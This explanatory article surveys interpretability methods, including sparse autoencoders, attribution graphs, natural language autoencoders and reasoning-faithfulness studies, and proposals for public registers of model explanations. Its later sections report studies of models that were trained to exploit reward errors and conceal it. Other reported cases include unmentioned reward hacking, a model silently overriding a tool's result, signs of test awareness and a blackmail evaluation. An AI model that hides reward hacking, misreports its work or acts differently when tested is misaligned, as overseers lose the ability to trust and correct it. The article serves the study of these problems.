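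Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, worked on GPT-2 small, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They studied its attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in a text. They first used sparse autoencoders to split each head's activity into simpler elements, called latents, then looked for rules that predict when a latent becomes active. They describe three types:

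- **Skip-gram rules** combine an earlier word with a later one. For example, one latent becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- **Absence rules** describe words that prevent a latent from becoming active. One latent normally responds to the end of a web address, but not if the address contains "twitter".
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something appears. One latent responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

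To find the skip-gram rules, the researchers took 100 promising earlier elements for each latent, paired each with 100 later ones, and ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the latents well. The rules worked best in the early layers, while latents in later layers needed more rules and were still described less well. Absence rules were also common, affecting more than a quarter of the latents even in the first layer. People who look only at texts that activate a latent would easily miss these rules, because the relevant texts are those where the latent doesn't activate.

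The test was also fairly easy, because Friedman and colleagues compared the texts that activated a latent most strongly with random texts that did not activate it. Random texts contain few near misses, such as a web address with "twitter" in it, so a rule that was too broad would usually still pass. The rules predict the activity of individual latents, and nobody has yet combined them to explain what GPT-2 writes.

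Researchers have extracted rules from larger models when the task is narrow. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) studies two guard models, with five and eight billion parameters, that judge whether a text is harmful. The extracted rules have the form "IF this concept is present DESPITE that one". They matched 71% to 98% of one model's verdicts, depending on the dataset. The rules describe only how the models judge harmfulness, not how they produce language in general.

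An extracted rule can agree well with a model's outputs even if the model does not follow that rule internally. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) tested for this by switching off small groups of neurons and checking whether the behaviour described by a rule broke down. They found the responsible neurons more reliably when the rule closely matched the model's real behaviour.

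### Training a readable model from the start

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should train a readable model from the start instead of extracting rules from a black box. If the extracted rules matched the black box perfectly, a lender could use them and discard it. Otherwise, the rules misstate its decisions for some applicants, and a reader can't tell which.

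Rudin's argument depends on readable models being accurate enough, and some of the best evidence comes from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released home-loan records for a competition in explaining black-box models. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead. She and Joanna Radin later reported that the readable and black-box models they tried differed in accuracy by less than 1%, which could have been due to chance. In criminal justice, Angelino and colleagues found that three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula used in US courts.

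Both examples use a modest number of meaningful features. Eshbaugh's insurance data also had meaningful features, but the network scored 0.87 against the plain linear model's 0.78. A more flexible readable model might have closed that gap, so developers should try several such models before accepting a black box. Ciatto and colleagues add that even trees and linear models become hard to read as the data grow more complex. A readable model can also be unfair, or kept secret, as COMPAS was.

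Some researchers are trying to make neural networks themselves readable. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) trains networks whose weights settle at −1, 0 or 1, so that each unit can act as a logical operation such as AND or OR. In the best case, an engineer can then read off a formula that matches the trained network exactly.

Across six small datasets, Leandro obtained only one formula that needed no approximation. It came from MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots, and was right for 97.2% of test cases. The average over ten training runs was 71.4%.

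A condition missing from the formula explains the remaining 2.8% of errors better than Leandro's explanation, deliberate noise in the data. The published definition of MONK-3 accepts robots whose jacket is not blue and whose body is not octagonal, and also any robot with a green jacket and a sword. The formula describes its network perfectly, but it uses only body shape and jacket colour. It therefore cannot express the exception for swords, much as the loan rule left out the guarantor. Exactly 12 of the 432 test robots, or 2.8%, qualify only through that exception.

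Nobody has built a readable model that performs as well as the best neural networks on images or general-purpose language. Developers who want to understand these networks still have to study them directly, although they were not designed to be readable.

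## How are the insides of language models explained?

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Researchers call these lists activations. They hold what the model has computed about the text so far, but a single number in the list rarely stands for one thing. The usual hypothesis for why is called superposition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a 2026 critique, describes it as models having more concepts than dimensions (numbers in the list), so that the concepts overlap.

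Sparse autoencoders deal with the overlap by breaking an activation into pieces that a person can label. Two methods from 2026 are meant to describe an activation directly in words.

### Splitting activity into latents

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few elements of a large dictionary. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes it in two steps:

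$$z=f(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=g(W_d z+b_d)$$

Here *h* is the activation, a list of *D* numbers. The encoder turns it into *z*, a list of *K* latents, where *K* is much larger than *D*. The decoder then uses *z* to produce *ĥ*, an approximate copy of *h*. In the simplest version *g* does nothing, so *ĥ* is a weighted sum of the dictionary's elements. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to minimise the average of

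$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}|z_k|$$

The first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises the use of many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer versions limit the number of active latents in other ways. The language model itself doesn't change.

To illustrate the second term, suppose a network stores three loan facts in two numbers, with (1, 0) for a steady income, (0, 1) for arrears and (0.6, 0.8) for a missing guarantor. An activation of (0.6, 0.8) could mean a missing guarantor, or a mixture of income at strength 0.6 and arrears at 0.8. Both interpretations reproduce the activation exactly, but the latents add up to 1 in the first and 1.4 in the second. Training therefore favours the missing guarantor, which would be wrong if the network had stored the mixture. The method assumes that models combine only a few concepts at a time, and reproducing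 the activations accurately doesn't prove that they do.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Neuronpedia, a public database of model internals, lists a dictionary of 16,384 latents for one layer of Google's small Gemma 2 model. An average of about 71 are active on each token.

### From a latent to a scored description

Latent 1681 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small responds to *Star Wars*. It comes from a set of sparse autoencoders that the researcher Joseph Bloom trained, which expand the model's 768 numbers per token into 24,576 latents. It became a database entry in four steps:

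1. Run the model on a large sample of text and record how active the latent is at each token. For layer 2 of the same set, the sample had 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens.
2. Collect the passages where the latent is most active.
3. Write a short description of what they have in common. A second language model usually does this, but here Johnny Lin, who built Neuronpedia, wrote the description himself.
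4. Score the description. GPT-4 gave this one 96.

The scoring method came from OpenAI. Using only the description, a language model predicts how active the latent will be at each token of a passage. Software then compares the predictions with the real activity, and a perfect match scores 100. A score of 96 means that the description alone was enough to predict the latent's activity very well on the passages tested. The test has the same weakness as the one for attention rules. Because the passages are a mix of strong activations and random text, the description "cat" could still score well for a latent that responded to "cat" only after a colour.

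Each score cost Lin about $0.24, so scoring every latent in the set's 12 layers would have cost around $70,000. The research group EleutherAI later built a cheaper pipeline and estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with an open model would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods.

One of the cheaper tests is called fuzzing. As Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* explains, a judge model reads the description and a passage with some tokens highlighted, and decides whether the latent should be active on them. The test uses 100 passages that activate the latent, ten from each of ten levels of strength, and 100 that don't. The score is

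$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{TP}{P}+\frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

*TP*/*P* is the share of activating passages that the judge recognises, and *TN*/*N* is the share of the others that it rejects. A description so vague that the judge always answers yes scores 0.5. If the judge recognises 64% of the activating passages and rejects 88% of the others, the score is 0.76.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which studied Llama 3.2 1B, descriptions of latents had a median fuzzing score of 0.76. Average recall was 0.64, so judges missed about a third of the cases where latents were active. According to the paper, this is because the describing model is given the examples that activate a latent most strongly, while the test also includes weak ones. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gave the describing model 40 examples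 spread over ten levels of activation strength.

A description can also fail because it covers only the text that activates a latent and omits the latent's effect on the model's next word, which for some latents matters more. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives the example of a Gemma latent that an older method labelled "citation numbers". The token after its strongest activation was always "8", so a newer method labelled it "say 8". To score such effects directly, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced intervention scoring, which changes a latent's activity and tests whether the description fits the change in output.

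Two reasonable descriptions of the same latent may predict different things. For one GPT-2 latent, Neuronpedia stores both "numbers indicating points being scored in different contexts" and "instances of the word 'score'". The number in "won by 12" would fit the first but not the second, so a researcher searching for latents about sport could find or miss this one depending on the description.

### Do latents beat simpler tools?

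A latent with a good description should be useful for controlling a model or detecting something in it. In 2025 Wu, Arora and colleagues tested both uses in AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts for two Gemma 2 models. To test control, they increased the activity of the latent for a concept and rated whether the model's answer included the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. On a scale from 0 to 2, sparse autoencoders averaged about 0.17, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89. A much simpler internal method also did better than sparse autoencoders, at about 0.24. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and adds the difference to the model's activity.

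The result is hard to dismiss, because the concepts came from descriptions of latents. But the benchmark also chose latents by their descriptions, so it tested the descriptions as well as the latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied later in 2025 that a latent that activates on a concept in the input may have little effect on whether that concept appears in the output. When they selected latents by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and worked nearly as well as methods trained on labelled examples. Prompting is still far easier for someone who only wants to change an answer.

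In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the raw activations fitted to labelled examples, detected them almost perfectly. Detectors built from the autoencoder's latents did worse, and training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team concluded that fundamental research on sparse autoencoders deserved less priority, partly because the autoencoders miss some concepts and split others in misleading ways.

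A probe needs labelled examples, however, so it can only find what someone has already thought to look for. The DeepMind team still considered sparse autoencoders useful for exploring a model without knowing what it contains. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a large new collection of them, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), and a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool". The tests are strong evidence against using latents when a developer can name the target in advance, but they are less informative about searching for unknown problems.

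### Linking latents into an account of one output

An attribution graph is a local explanation that shows how latents connect to produce a particular answer. Descriptions of single latents can't explain the answer, since many latents are active at once and affect one another. To build a graph, researchers replace parts of the model with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces what a component of the model does to an activation instead of copying the activation. Software then runs the model on the prompt, calculates how strongly each active latent affects later latents and the output, and removes the weak links.

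In a well-known example published in March 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state.

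Researchers later used a graph to trace a mistake in reporting. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a latent for "ends in 91", active since the model first read the question, outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The model had worked out an answer before using the tool and relied on that answer.

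Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that such graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps, and the missing part is large. In the research that introduced them, a version of the model rebuilt with transcoders chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are successes from a much larger set of attempts. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

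The researchers reply that an attribution graph need not rely on the rebuilt model's output. For each prompt, they add correction terms so that the graph reproduces the original model's output, and they display these terms as errors. A reader can then see how much of the answer passes through unexplained parts. Researchers can also test a proposed step by changing its latents, as in the Dallas example. Attribution graphs are therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but a graph with large errors may leave out the step that mattered.

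### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the dictionary of latents with ordinary text. They consist of two copies of the language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the method's main paper, the objective is to minimise

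$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\bigl[\|h-AR(z)\|_2^2\bigr]$$

Here *z* is the verbalizer's text and *AR*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, because the verbalizer otherwise produced nonsense. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor could use. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 30% to 40% after the first stage.

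The method helped Anthropic find a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's texts referred to Russian well before the question contained any obvious clue, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

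They also ran a more controlled test on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the cause of this behaviour by questioning the model and using various tools. Agents with an NLA could find it without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't help, with or without that data. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which described the errors, because searching these already worked well. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

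### Can the texts be false and still work?

The training objective of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't require its text to be true. For example, a note reading "the refused woman with arrears and a mortgage" could lead a clerk to the right loan file even if the woman had no mortgage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes this general objection, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested it. In that test, a monitoring model used NLA explanations to compare the true account of an activation with false alternatives.

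| False alternative | Share of comparisons the true account won |
|---|---|
| An account of a different activation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| A fluent account with 1, 2 or 4 false claims | 56% to 64% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The explanations contained plenty of information about their activations, since each one was enough to identify the right activation. They were little help in deciding whether a particular claim was true, which a safety inspector would usually need to know.

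Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their NLAs' explanations often contain invented details. The explanation for a text on Korean history referred to a royal chronicle that the text didn't mention. They recommend relying on broad themes and on claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. They also tested whether the explanations reflect something that affects the model's behaviour. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from it and added the difference to the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This supports the theme of the explanation but not each of its details.

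It is unclear whether more training would help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training, whereas Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased. These results need not conflict, because Chen studied open models (Qwen, Gemma and Apertus), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude, and they used different measures. Chen also trained the verbalizer on the range of activations that fit a description instead of a single activation, which slowed the growth of unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims by changing the method. On some of their auditing tests, though, performance improved early in training and then got worse as training continued.

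The computation NLAs require also limits their use. Training one for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 processors. Each explanation of an activation is then about 500 tokens long, so applying the NLA to every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens gives a list of words instead of a paragraph, and it needs no second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, introduces it. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each number in one list changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers averaged the slopes between that layer's activations and the final layer's:

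$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions *t* and all later positions *t′*. Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate this general tendency from the activation's effect in a particular text.

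For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the part of the activation for "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such two-step questions, this kind of swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

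To find out whether the lens captures something special, they built each concept's representation by another method and divided it into the part that the lens can express and the rest. On 90 questions, exchanging each part had these effects:

| Part exchanged | New answer as expected |
|---|---|
| The part the lens can express | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the lens words held fixed | 6% |

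The first part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that much of the remaining effect also passed through words the lens can read.

The lens is much less informative about processing that doesn't depend on such words. In one test, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. Claude changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

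### Is a model's stated reasoning faithful?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is the easiest explanation to obtain. If a lender used such a model, an applicant could read its reasoning without any special tool. But the model generates this text too, so it can be plausible without describing what produced the decision.

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint. Suppose a lender's model reads an applicant's file with and without a note that the branch manager wants a refusal. If the model approves her without the note and refuses her with it, the note changed the decision, so written reasoning that mentions only her arrears is unfaithful. Researchers also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the text.

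In the 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic examined multiple-choice questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit planted errors in their reward system almost every time, but in most of the test environments they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

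In another 2025 study, Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints. They asked whether one thing was larger than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. A model that answers yes both times, with a fluent argument for each, probably chose yes for some reason other than those arguments. GPT-4o mini gave such contradictory pairs for 13% of questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so for 0.04%. This test is narrower than those with hints because a model can answer consistently and still leave out what influenced it.

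The research organisation METR replied in August 2025 that simple hints make reasoning look less informative than it is, because a model can copy a hinted answer without any written working. When METR made the hints so complicated that the model had to work through them, the reasoning almost always showed that it had used them. This is reassuring for an inspector looking for an elaborate plan, but less so for a loan decision, where one improper fact could change the result without any written steps.

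In 2026 researchers began to compare a model's written reasoning with readings of its internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked for an odd one. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's texts did. When the team edited those texts to say that even numbers were penalised, odd answers became more common, which suggests the unmentioned reward was affecting the choice. The effect depended on small details of the set-up, and the team couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

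The researchers also looked for signs that Claude was treating a task as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA's texts contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10, Claude's own writing never did. For comparison, the signs appeared in two of 50 transcripts (4%) of ordinary coding work. With so few transcripts, the true rate for ordinary work could be as high as about 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence of test awareness. Experiments that changed the conditions give better evidence. The signs became more common when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and they became rarer or stayed at the same level when the prompts were more realistic.

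NLAs can also miss what a model writes openly. In an evaluation of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Claude's written reasoning more often mentioned being tested than the NLA's texts did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, but even the NLA's texts for tokens next to Claude's written remarks about a test gave no sign of it.

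## Why build a shared public database of explanations?

If every lender deposited an explanation of its model in one searchable public database, in a common format, a refused applicant could find out which lenders take guarantors into account. A regulator could look for lenders whose models rely on something they shouldn't, and a researcher could reuse an explanation instead of producing it again. Researchers have proposed such a register in some detail, and a student in Delft built a small database of explanations for image classifiers.

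### A register for comparing systems

In 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for ideas on AI accountability. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, Nicholas Perello and Yair Zick replied with a white paper, which they summarise in UMass Amherst's *Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (2023). They wanted a public register of test results for high-risk AI systems, including feature attributions, which they call "input influence measures". They argued that these measures can expose a credit-rating model that uses race or a proxy for it, such as zip code.

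*Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) develops the proposal, and its January 2026 version includes an invented register of hiring systems. The influence measures suggest that System A764 discriminates directly, because it uses race itself. System B766 seems to discriminate indirectly, through zip code. A buyer who wants to avoid discrimination would prefer System C767, which is about as accurate and has a smaller gap in hiring rates between groups.

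Such comparisons could help people who sue employers over hiring practices in the United States. If a plaintiff shows that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, the employer may reply that the business needs it. The plaintiff then has to identify another practice that meets the same need with less harm. Plaintiffs seldom know of one, and the register would give them a list of possible alternatives. A court would still have to decide whether the alternative met the employer's needs.

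The loan model can show what an entry might look like. The table gives the average size of each fact's Shapley value, ignoring its sign, across all eight files for the original lender and two invented competitors.

| Approval rule | Steady income | Arrears | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income AND (no arrears OR a guarantor) | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Steady income AND no arrears | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
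| Steady income AND (arrears OR a guarantor) | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

An applicant with arrears can see that a guarantor would not help at the second lender. But the averages hide the direction of each effect, so the first and third lenders have identical entries even though the third prefers people who have missed payments. Buckley and colleagues would also publish explanations of individual test cases, which would show the difference.

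The attribution method matters even more when auditors look for discrimination. If a system receives an applicant's race but uses only her zip code, SHAP's marginal approach to missing facts gives race a score of zero. The conditional approach can give race a nonzero score, because knowing someone's race changes the best guess about her zip code. The register could then make indirect discrimination look like direct discrimination. A high score for zip code doesn't prove discrimination either, since an employer might use zip code to estimate travel time. Buckley and colleagues accept that to confirm discrimination by proxy, auditors would have to examine how the developer trained the model.

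### How a system would get its entry

Under this proposal, each country or region would have an AI office that tests companies' systems over the internet. The office would send test cases to a system, receive its decisions and calculate the scores, without seeing the inside of the model. The test data would also serve as the reference population for SHAP, so that scores for different systems would be comparable.

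Companies might train their models on the test data, so the office would publish one half and keep the other half secret. It could then make two checks:

| Comparison | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|
| The company's own results and the office's results, both on the public half | The company's results are mistaken or invented |
| The office's results on the public half and on the secret half | The developer trained or adjusted the model on the public half |

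Buckley and colleagues stress that a gap can also have an innocent cause, such as careless data handling, so it would lead to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty.

### The Delft prototype

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Data Model for Computer Vision Explainability, Fairness, and Robustness*, Karnani (2023) worked out what a database of explanations would have to contain. Karnani based a first design on 63 papers, tried to fit four image datasets into it, and revised it after interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners.

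The resulting database links each image to the model's predictions, saliency maps, and the names of what people saw in the highlighted areas. It also records what the model should have used. For one photograph of a hairy woodpecker, a user can see that the model relied on the background instead of the bird. Other fields describe the people who labelled the images, including their experience and reliability, so users can decide how much to trust them.

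Many interviewees liked the idea, and five talked about publishing their own data through it. Karnani then asked two more people to try the database by either adding a dataset or searching the existing ones, and both chose to search. One, a doctoral researcher, had first planned to add a dataset but found that describing what the model had used in each image took too much time. The other, a machine-learning engineer, struggled to write database queries that combined several tables.

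Two people are too few to measure how often users would contribute. Still, the researcher gave up at the step that produces the explanations, and without them the database would be an ordinary collection of images and models.

### Does the case for sharing hold up?

The argument for a shared database is that explanations take many resources to make but few to reuse, and are more credible when outsiders can check them.

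The cost of producing explanations varies greatly. Describing images by hand is slow, and labelling all the latents of a language model can cost thousands of dollars, but a lender can explain the refusal in the loan example by running its model three more times. Sharing explanations would save such a lender little money. The expensive part of a register is its test data, and sharing that saves money because every company can use the same set.

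Explanations are easy to reuse only when several people study the same model. Everyone who downloads GPT-2 gets the same weights, so a description of one of its latents is useful to all of them. An explanation of one lender's model can't be reused for another's, although a regulator can compare the two. Using the same test data makes that comparison fair, but the scores then describe how each model treats the people in that data, so a lender that mainly serves the self-employed might get a score based largely on employees.

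The third premise is right in principle, but publishing an explanation doesn't by itself let outsiders check it. An outsider who reads in an explanation that zip code has no influence needs to run the model to check. The proposed office could do so if the company connects the model it uses on real applicants and that model behaves the same way when tested. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but gave harmless answers to the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations didn't reveal the discrimination.

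Buckley and colleagues know of this work and recommend secret test data and tests that resemble normal use. They also expect companies to avoid cheating because exposure would hurt their share price, citing Volkswagen's emissions scandal. But that example supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, since Volkswagen faced the same risk and still sold cars for years with software that recognised an emissions test.

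### Secrets, rivals and private data

Companies will object that their models are trade secrets, an argument that courts also hear when someone asks for the reasons behind a decision. Under the proposal, testing needs only inputs and outputs, so a company can keep its code and the model's internal numbers secret. This protects a large model better than a small one, because anyone who sees the answers to all eight loan files knows the lender's entire rule. The office could withhold some results from the public, but outsiders would then have less to check.

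Explanations can also help a rival copy a model. If a model is a weighted sum of 50 features, a rival needs 51 scores to work out the weights and the starting value. A single score is enough if it comes with the gradient, because the gradient lists all 50 weights. In 2018 Milli and colleagues reported that gradients also make more complicated models easier to copy. In their experiments, copying a model took orders of magnitude fewer queries with gradient explanations than with predictions. But they chose their own queries, whereas a reader of the register would see results only for a fixed set of test cases.

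Explanations can also leak information about the people in the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If all the training records came from patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) found that gradient-based explanations leak this information. A model often makes more confident predictions on records it was trained on, so small changes to those records affect its output less, and gradient-based explanations measure that effect.

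The privacy risk depends on the model and the explanation method. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that leakage varies with the number of features and classes and with overfitting, where a model partly memorises its training data. Integrated Gradients generally leaked less than plain gradients. A simple, readable model fitted to imitate a black box can leak more than the black box itself.

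There are several defences against these attacks, but they may make explanations worse. According to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), explanation methods that alter the input and observe the output resist the attacks comparatively well, partly because they use unrealistic inputs, but such inputs can also make the explanation less faithful. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) examines differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. *DeepLeak* (2026) tries to protect the explanations themselves.

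The proposed register's best protection is probably that it would publish explanations for the office's test cases, not for a lender's customers, so an attacker couldn't look up a customer's explanation there. The proposal also suggests that companies might have to explain each important decision to the person concerned. Publishing those explanations would bring back the risk, because they would concern real people.

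### Keeping entries current and comparable

An explanation describes one version of a model. GPT-2 no longer changes, which makes a database like Neuronpedia easier to maintain, but a lender may retrain its model every few months, and each new version would need new entries. Buckley and colleagues hope automatic testing will limit the work this takes.

That could still take a lot of computing. With 50 features, sampling Shapley values for 1,000 test applicants could require 500 million predictions after every update. TreeSHAP avoids most of this work for tree models, but it needs access to the trees themselves, which an office that sees only inputs and outputs doesn't have. An office could reduce the computing by testing fewer applicants or accepting less precise scores.

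There is no common format either. Buckley and colleagues propose one modelled on financial reporting, in which companies in different countries file accounts in a shared computer format with local additions. They would also give each AI system an identifier that stays the same in every register. Karnani's work suggests that AI might need many local additions. The Delft database accepts only images with a single label, but one participant, who worked on cancer scans, needed several labels per image and sometimes text. A shared format also can't settle what the numbers mean, because researchers still disagree about what an attribution should measure, whereas accountants have rules for what counts as revenue.

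### Who would deposit an unflattering entry?

Buckley and colleagues expect competition to persuade companies to take part. They compare the register to crash-test programmes for new cars. Manufacturers with anti-lock brakes brought them to the testers and got better ratings than their competitors, and regulators eventually made the brakes compulsory. But those manufacturers were advertising a strength, so the example doesn't explain why the maker of System A764 would publish evidence that its product uses race, especially in a register meant to help plaintiffs find such evidence. To get that evidence, the office would have to make entries compulsory, which the proposal allows each jurisdiction to do.

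Even a government's own register can have important gaps. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) studied Canada's public list of the AI systems its government uses. The list omits Chinook, a widely criticized tool involved in processing visas and permits. The study attributes such omissions to how officials define and classify AI, so a legal duty to register would need a definition of AI that covers the disputed systems.

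### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI systems have caused harm, is a useful precedent because its founders also hoped that companies would share information that made them look bad. It began with the Partnership on AI, a group of more than 80 organisations including Apple, Facebook, the BBC and the American Civil Liberties Union. Shen (2018) reported the plan in *Here's Why Members of This AI Partnership With Google and Facebook*, an article for the news magazine Fortune. Terah Lyons, the partnership's director, hoped that companies would learn from one another's mistakes and that the public could use the database from early 2019. The article mentions no company that promised to report its own failures.

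Outsiders supply most of the entries. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and a group of editors decides whether to include it. Sean McGregor, who started the database, reviews its record in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). He is proud of its achievements and says the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, based its incident-reporting framework partly on this work. But he had wanted companies and governments to collect and share incidents too, and he writes that this "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

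McGregor blames legal liability more than indifference. If a company writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone, a plaintiff's lawyers can demand it in court. He points to a March 2026 trial about social media addiction, in which a jury found Meta and Google liable while some 2,000 similar cases were waiting. Many companies record complaints and bugs but avoid calling them incidents. Governments are also reluctant to collect evidence of harm because it could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. The EU's AI Act and a California law require reports only of the most serious cases.

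His advice is now more modest than the original plan. He suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into requirements for engineers. He also suggests that governments start with security incidents, since they have long experience sharing information about them. This might well make products safer, but it would give the public little information.

A database of explanations depends on companies even more. Journalists can report that a chatbot harmed someone without its maker's help, and volunteers can file the story, but nobody can work out from a news story how much a lender's model relies on zip codes. Outsiders can produce such explanations only if they can run the model, such as when its developer releases it openly. Otherwise they depend on what companies disclose, either by choice or because the law requires it.

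## What do the public databases of model internals contain?

Some developers publish their language models' weights, so that anyone can run the models and study how they work. Neuronpedia collects explanations and other data on 40 such models. OpenAI had already tried something similar on a smaller scale.

### OpenAI's forerunners

In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight image-recognition models. According to InfoQ (2020), visitors could see the images that activated a neuron most strongly, visualisations of the features it had learned, and plots of its responses to families of artificial images. Visitors had to interpret these pictures themselves. OpenAI's announcement, *Microscope*, calls the eight models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in many laboratories so that they can compare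 results. Analytics India Magazine reported that OpenAI expected Microscope to be most useful as a lasting reference for such comparisons.

OpenAI's next release, from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), contains written descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, with a score for each description. GPT-4 produced both the descriptions and the scores.

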